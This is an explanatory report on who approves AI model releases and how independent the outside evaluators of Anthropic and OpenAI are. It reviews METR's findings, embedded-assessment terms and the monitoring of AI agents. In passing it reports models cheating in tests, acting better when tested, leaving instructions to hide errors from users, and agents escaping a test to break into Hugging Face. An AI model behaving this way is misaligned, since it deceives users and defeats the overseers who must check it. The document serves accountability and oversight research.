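| Back-checks or inspections alone | False or careless reporting | Moderate, mainly from auditing | Inspectors without a stake, and secrecy about what they will check |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | Mixed; it made advice worse in some experiments | Readers who can reject the assessor or get a second opinion |
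| Rotation | Long relationships and self-review | Mixed; some support for changing partners | A successor whom the client does not choose |
| Cooling-off periods | Leniency in return for a future job | Weak | A long enough wait that covers moves in every direction |
| Bans on consulting for audit clients | Leniency to win other contracts | Weak | Limits on the client's power to replace the auditor |
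| Accreditation | Incompetence and some fraud | Weak | Regular checks and real withdrawals of accreditation |
| Separating EIA institutes from approving agencies | The agency's stake in the institute's fees | Weak | An end to informal ties as well as ownership |
| Type A status under ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection by the designer, maker or owner | Weak | Someone other than the owner to choose the inspector |
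| Liability | Profitable false reports | Mixed; it made credit raters more cautious but less informative | A good chance of detection, provable fault and timely courts |

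## Who approves the release of an AI system, and what do they stand to gain?

Arle Hydro needs a public authority's consent to build its dam, even if that authority owns part of the company. In the United States, an AI developer generally needs only its own consent to release a new model. The closest parallel is the region that builds the dam through its own water agency. In November 2026 the Trump administration was still encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

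### From threshold to release

Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have safety policies that work in roughly the same way. Each company sets thresholds of dangerous capability and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. It then builds tests for those capabilities, runs them, interprets the results, publishes a report and decides whether to release the model.

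A high or vague threshold postpones the cost of the safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

A company that writes its own thresholds can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including detailed tests for warning signs, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published those tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current one contained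 general capability thresholds for the fourth level. Companies have good reasons to revise such policies as they learn more, but they don't have to consult others before relaxing a rule, as a public regulator usually must.

OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning, which may be right, is that one company's caution achieves little if a careless competitor takes its customers. The rule also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated developers' policies against 65 criteria in 2025 and found that none of the companies was near strong risk management, according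 to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

The developer decides how much testing to do. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described how Anthropic's staff ran thousands of safety tests in October 2024, including one in which they launched a thousand copies of an AI program to attack simulated targets. The number of attempts matters because a dangerous ability may appear only occasionally. Suppose a model can break into a well-defended system in 1% of attempts. Ten attempts would have about a 10% chance of revealing this, and 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance. A company in a hurry could therefore get a reassuring result by stopping early, without falsifying anything.

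Test results also need interpreting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the British evaluator Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting the work short to keep up with competitors. The experiments with litigants suggest that staff could reason this way sincerely. But developers do sometimes decide uncertain cases against their own interests. Anthropic applied its third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution.

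The developer normally describes its tests in a system card, a public report that accompanies the model, and decides what the card includes and when to publish it. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, so people were using the model before they could read the company's account of its safety.

Executives then make the final decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made it together. At OpenAI, an internal group advised, the company's leadership decided, and a committee of the board could reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decided. None of these policies required anyone outside the company to agree. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect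 some of its directors. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### What a delay costs the people who decide

A late release costs a developer sales and may also lower the company's value. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL said could be the largest such offering ever. Employees, including those who work on safety, often own shares too. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

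Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $20 million a day, and an engineer on the testing team owns $2 million of the company's shares. Three more months of testing would cost the company about $1.8 billion in sales. If the delay also lowered the share price by 5%, the engineer would lose $100,000 on paper, even with a fixed salary.

The company would bear part of the cost of a disaster through lawsuits and lost customers, but most of the harm from, say, a large cyberattack would fall on other people. A company could therefore profit from a release that left society worse off, as with the state that received 60.8% of a project's gains and felt a quarter of its harm. Its staff may still care a good deal about the people harmed. According to Mint, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough.

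Developers have also held models back. OpenAI waited nine months before releasing the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, citing possible misuse. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until the following year, after ChatGPT was released. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a publicly downloadable model to run more safety tests, then released it in August. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software security flaws, to selected organisations.

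These cases show that a financial stake does not always determine the decision, but not how often it does. The public hears about the delays that companies choose to announce, and rarely about the tests they cut short. Some of the delays also cost the companies little. OpenAI had little to sell in 2019, and postponing a free download for a few weeks loses few sales. Restricting Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic more, although it could still charge the organisations that used it.

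A company can also keep using a model without releasing it to the public. According to Rodriguez, by October 2026 Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any available outside the company. If such a model could sabotage research or speed up the development of its successors, the risk would begin before anyone had to decide whether to release it.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

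The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models. In these reviews it mostly examined Anthropic's argument and did not build its own case, and it had no power to stop a release.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by secretly spoiling safety research. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some test data with METR. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

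Anthropic at first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Staff read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and training that penalises such signs can produce a model that leaves them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's list of significant problems fell from six to three during the review. But METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

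In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought that Anthropic had not done enough to investigate whether the model might recognise tests and behave better in them than usual. In its own tests, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

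METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but an authority deciding before Anthropic's release would not have had it.

Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

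METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, criticised this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have counted 16 negative answers. The survey's title and wording also suggested that the company hoped to rule the capability out. Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

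The sample was also small. If 10% of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR (2026) noted in the summary of its original review that one of the five had never given a negative answer, and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as negative. In March, METR had written that all five had changed their answers. It discovered the error only after Anthropic gave it more detail, so a reviewer that relies on a company's account can easily repeat the company's mistake.

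METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. The review did not cover Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons or Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that selected organisations were already using.

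### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

METR and Anthropic disagreed more directly about the risk report of August 2026. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the version it shared privately with METR. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from data in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

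In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL reported that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic's wording was defensible, since 1.97 is below 2. A single figure just under a limit is also much weaker evidence of bias than the cluster of such readings that Gujarat's auditors reported. But the estimate's uncertainty was far larger than the gap of 0.03, so Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it had given in private.

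METR also spent about 11 weeks measuring how much Anthropic's model development had accelerated, with access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 interviews. It judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

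Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's earlier reviews in March and May, but it let METR publish both. METR had to rephrase only one minor point in the March review and changed nothing in the May review.

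Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The safety argument is plausible, because such a roadmap could speed up the whole industry. But Anthropic also gains commercially by keeping the details from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

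Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the reviews, which found real errors. The reviews are weak evidence about developers that have not opened their risk reports to similar scrutiny. In October 2026, Anthropic also gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, with narrower redaction rights, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

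### Using AI to assess AI

Anthropic now relies on its own models for some of its self-assessment. It used them to rate its research work on its R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

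This is an unusual form of self-review, and the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A high figure might impress investors, but it would also suggest that Anthropic was close to one of its own thresholds. The model may also simply make mistakes, overlooking the same faults it tends to produce. In its March review, METR had recommended using several different models for important checks and having people verify the results.

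METR had also advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, a programming tool, up from 10%. Anthropic reported that by August, an automated monitor was checking every action AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) took on its most-used internal platform. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which might mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor missed much of what they did wrong. At OpenAI, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking a system that monitors the company's agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, METR announced in October 2026.

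### Do governments have a stake too?

Several governments make money from AI, so if a government took over the release decision because executives had too much to gain, it could have a conflict of interest too.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, or 433 million shares, for $8.9 billion. Every $1 rise in the share price adds $433 million to the value of the holding. The Commerce Department made the investment and agreed not to take a seat on the board. The department does not approve AI models, but it licenses exports of advanced AI chips, so it can restrict foreign sales by Intel's competitors, including Nvidia and AMD.

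The government also arranged to profit from the licences. In the same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The US constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to other countries.

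At that rate, approving a $1 billion sale would earn the US government $250 million, and refusing it would earn nothing. The officials who judge whether a sale endangers national security do not keep the money, just as the inspectors at the US offshore drilling agency did not keep the royalties, but their government still benefits if they approve. US earnings also depend on China, which in 2025 discouraged its companies from buying the Nvidia chips covered by the first agreement. The US government has a clear financial stake in these approvals, but they cover the sale of chips, not the release of the models trained on them.

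The Commerce Department also houses the federal institute that tests AI models. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart examined an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under voluntary agreements, and found that testers could get it to answer requests it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, had no power to block the release. Its position somewhat resembles that of Japan's old nuclear regulator, because its parent department also promotes the AI industry.

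State-backed funds own shares in AI developers. Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the leading investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Singapore and Abu Dhabi gain if these companies grow, but they do not decide whether an American developer may release a model.

The French state investment bank Bpifrance was an early investor in the AI developer Mistral, and in 2023 the French government argued for lighter rules on such companies' models in the EU's AI Act. France wanted a European rival to the American developers, which would have been reason enough to seek lighter rules even if it had owned no shares. Under the act, the European Commission can demand information about the most powerful models, fine their developers and restrict a model's availability, but developers do not need its approval before releasing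 a model.

China comes closest to the case of an authority that approves a dam it partly owns. Developers there generally must complete a security assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. In 2025, investors backed by Hangzhou and other cities put money into Zhipu, one of the country's leading AI developers. The regulator has a more direct link to ByteDance, which makes the popular chatbot Doubao. In 2021, a company part-owned by a fund that the regulator had helped set up bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

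Such a small holding gives the regulator little financial reason to approve a chatbot, and is probably meant for control. The review focuses mainly on illegal and politically sensitive content, so even a regulator with no shares might pay little attention to the catastrophic risks that METR and Anthropic were arguing about.

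## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI systems?

Outside evaluators are often the only people beyond an AI developer's own staff who see its unpublished evidence. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, OpenAI has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but until recently AI companies generally called in reviewers only when a model was almost ready for launch. A reviewer brought in that late can measure what the model does, but mostly has to take the company's word for how it trained the model and how its staff use it.

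An embedded evaluator works inside the AI developer, with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. By the end of November Anthropic had one arrangement roughly of this kind, and OpenAI had announced more limited arrangements with four organisations.

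### Two early investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried an embedded evaluation that summer, when two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

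OpenAI received a full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private, because a list of weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade the monitor. Simply stating that OpenAI had removed something seems less likely to have caused harm. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

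OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities they found in the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified this. They could do so by testing the safeguards again.

Time was a bigger constraint in a separate investigation. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and later returned twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents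 often got things wrong or left out key details.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced broader access for six METR employees. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making sure that a model does what its developer intends), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

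Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, although it could veto findings in METR's March and May reviews. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much better than those of the summer trial at OpenAI. But readers who learn that Anthropic removed some evidence still can't judge that evidence. The same problem arose with METR's separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

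The six METR evaluators working at Anthropic do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers helping Anthropic with other projects cannot see their material.

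Anthropic's concern about leaks is reasonable. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the separation prevents the six evaluators from showing their evidence to a sceptical colleague elsewhere in METR.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

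- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, they have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second tier.

The first tier offers the least protection against selective publication. If Anthropic commissioned five such reviews and approved only the most favourable for publication, the public could be misled even if all five evaluators were honest. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this.

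It is unclear which evaluators have first-tier access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic first announced that SecureBio had first-tier access but later deleted the statement, according to a correction to Soni's report, *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

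Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs added that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with the process, while six people can look at only a small part of what an AI developer does.

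Suppose 20,000 internal documents are relevant to a model's risks and only one reveals a serious problem. If six evaluators each read 30 different documents a day for 60 working days, they will read 10,800 in total and have a 54% chance of finding it. If they spend half their time on their own experiments, the chance falls to 27%. An employee who knows about the problem could direct them to the document on the first day. Talking freely to staff may therefore be more useful than access to another 10,000 documents.

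### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, each assessor receives "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its evaluation needs. These may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

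Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to study subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI has reason to investigate this because it found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

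Apollo will examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026): that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot do either simply because the information or finding is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but difficult to enforce, since a training record that embarrasses OpenAI may well contain trade secrets too. Apollo can at least explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

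The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement guards against rumours, but the rule on unapproved contacts could discourage an employee who has noticed a problem and fears for their job from approaching Apollo. Congress dealt with a similar problem at Boeing by giving the company's authorised representatives direct contact with the regulator.

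Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its six-week pilot with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will start in early December and study whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without actually doing it). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

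Transluce controls its report, with two important exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, which seems a much broader category than Anthropic's. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests caught 90% of the deception in a released model but 40% in an internal one, the public would see only the first figure. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's staff and executives can't settle. Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. The committee can act on a bad result more easily than the public can, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

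METR is to assess OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR would choose its own priorities within that run and take samples of model versions, training records and monitoring reports. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring system.

Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the description supports him. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its job is not to tell the public whether they are safe.

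In the table below, a dash means that the term is unclear.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | — | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing power | METR takes no fee | — |
| Who picks the evaluator's staff | — | — | OpenAI must approve them | — | — |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Samples from one large training run | "Deep access" to models and systems |
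| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages it | Staff selected by OpenAI | Published terms don't mention it | — | — |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — | — |
| Control of publication | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo, with limits on what employees say | Transluce, except for internal-only models | — | Goodfire will publish some findings |
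| Disputes | METR can object to redactions publicly | Apollo can explain their effect publicly | OpenAI contact, executives, then a board committee | — | — |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". An ordinary employee can ask a colleague an awkward question without getting permission first. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo's terms do not seem comparable either. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

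Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors could investigate and had set different terms for each. It also noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying similar questions would have. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about its interpretation, but anyone can check the footnote. The magazine's complaint that OpenAI calls the assessments "collaborations" is weaker, since even a hostile auditor needs some cooperation from the company.

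Mowshowitz also concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. He pointed out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under the voluntary White House accord but not the pledge. He was still pleased, because he considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. The company also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved, and that they had a process for getting official statements about things they had heard informally.

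This reply is partly fair. Four organisations examining different questions might discover more than one organisation with better access would, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the terms. Altman used OpenAI's own employees as the benchmark, and the company knows what its employees can see. A month earlier, Anthropic's agreement with METR had also shown that a developer could offer more.

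In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. According to NDTV, someone familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Evaluators therefore seem able to improve their terms by bargaining, but each must negotiate with a company that can choose another evaluator.

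### A minimum standard

A common standard would strengthen the evaluators' position in these negotiations. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as covering an evaluator's access, resources, analytic autonomy and openness about its methods. An evaluator should at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. It also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, the methods and how the findings are presented.

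METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably comes closest to these conditions, though the ban on studying the architecture limits how far METR can examine a model's internals. Transluce seems to have the minimum access and will have its computing costs covered. Its autonomy is more doubtful, because OpenAI selects which tests it can review and prevents it from publishing anything about internal-only models. Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier do not fully control how they present their findings if they need permission to publish.

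Transluce will use AEF-1 to disclose its working conditions in its final report, but the coin-jar experiments suggest that readers may not adjust enough for such disclosures. Transluce has also promised to list the requests OpenAI refused. That list should be more useful than a general warning, because readers can use it to see which conclusions to doubt.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues, who work at Oxford and two other institutions, asked whether an evaluator could continue its work over several years without depending on whoever supplies its resources. Their framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), divides power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests require.

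The paper applies the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and to three joint exercises by an international network of ten government AI safety institutes. In one exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. No document shows that Kenya ran any of the models itself. Across the cases, evaluators who had authority over the design of an evaluation but not over its infrastructure were at most partially independent.

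That result is partly built into the framework, which counts evaluators as less independent if they could lose their infrastructure over a critical finding. The researchers also worked from a few documented projects and did not test whether dependent evaluators reached more favourable conclusions. The framework still helps separate kinds of control that people often confuse. For example, METR largely decides what to investigate at Anthropic, but it works on Anthropic's hardware and inside Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic can decide whether to invite it back.

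### Dependence without fees

METR doesn't risk losing a fee, but it could lose access to developers' models. In the earlier inequality for deliberate leniency, V would then be the value of a future invitation. An evaluator that studies unreleased models can't simply find another client, because each developer is the only source of its own models. Adan and colleagues cite research on "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, even if nobody censors them.

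METR's record is some evidence that criticism need not end an evaluator's relationship with a developer that wants outside scrutiny. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of its own researchers in May and received much better access in October. In November it said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's research had accelerated. This record doesn't show how a developer less willing to be scrutinised would react, or whether METR ever softened its criticism.

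Developers also supply computing power. They have given METR free tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge for use of their models), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*. METR said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it computing credits and some kinds of non-public access.

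If an evaluator spends $16 million of its own money in a year and receives tokens worth $4 million from one developer, that developer supplies a fifth of its resources. Arle Hydro's fee made up the same share of the small consultancy's income. METR could probably pay for its tokens if it had to, since by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it could not buy access to a model that is not for sale.

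METR is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend directly on the developer's approval for its income, but its donors may have their own links to the developer. METR was part of the Alignment Research Center until 2023, and in 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to that center. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic. The connection is old and indirect, and METR's recent reviews of Anthropic don't seem biased in the company's favour.

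Future donations may raise a more serious problem. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of it presumably in Anthropic shares. If some of that money goes to AI safety nonprofits, evaluators could depend on donors who can give more when the company's share price rises. An evaluator could refuse such gifts, but it would still compete for staff and computing power with others that might accept them.

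People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Former employees know where a company is likely to keep its most revealing records, so banning them would deprive evaluators of useful expertise. Moves from evaluator to developer carry more risk, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who might hire them. Six months in a shared office could also create a familiarity threat under the auditors' code. Transluce's published terms for its work at OpenAI do not mention a cooling-off period. The companies worry instead that evaluators might take their secrets to a competitor.

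### Evaluators with business ties

According to Clubic, Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses free tokens and borrowed hardware, so it may not fully meet the condition of operational independence. Some of Anthropic's other potential evaluators have much larger business ties to AI developers than METR does.

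Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, on a partnership that would cover model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Tom's Hardware reported that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards. In December 2025, the two companies formed a business group to help large companies adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it.

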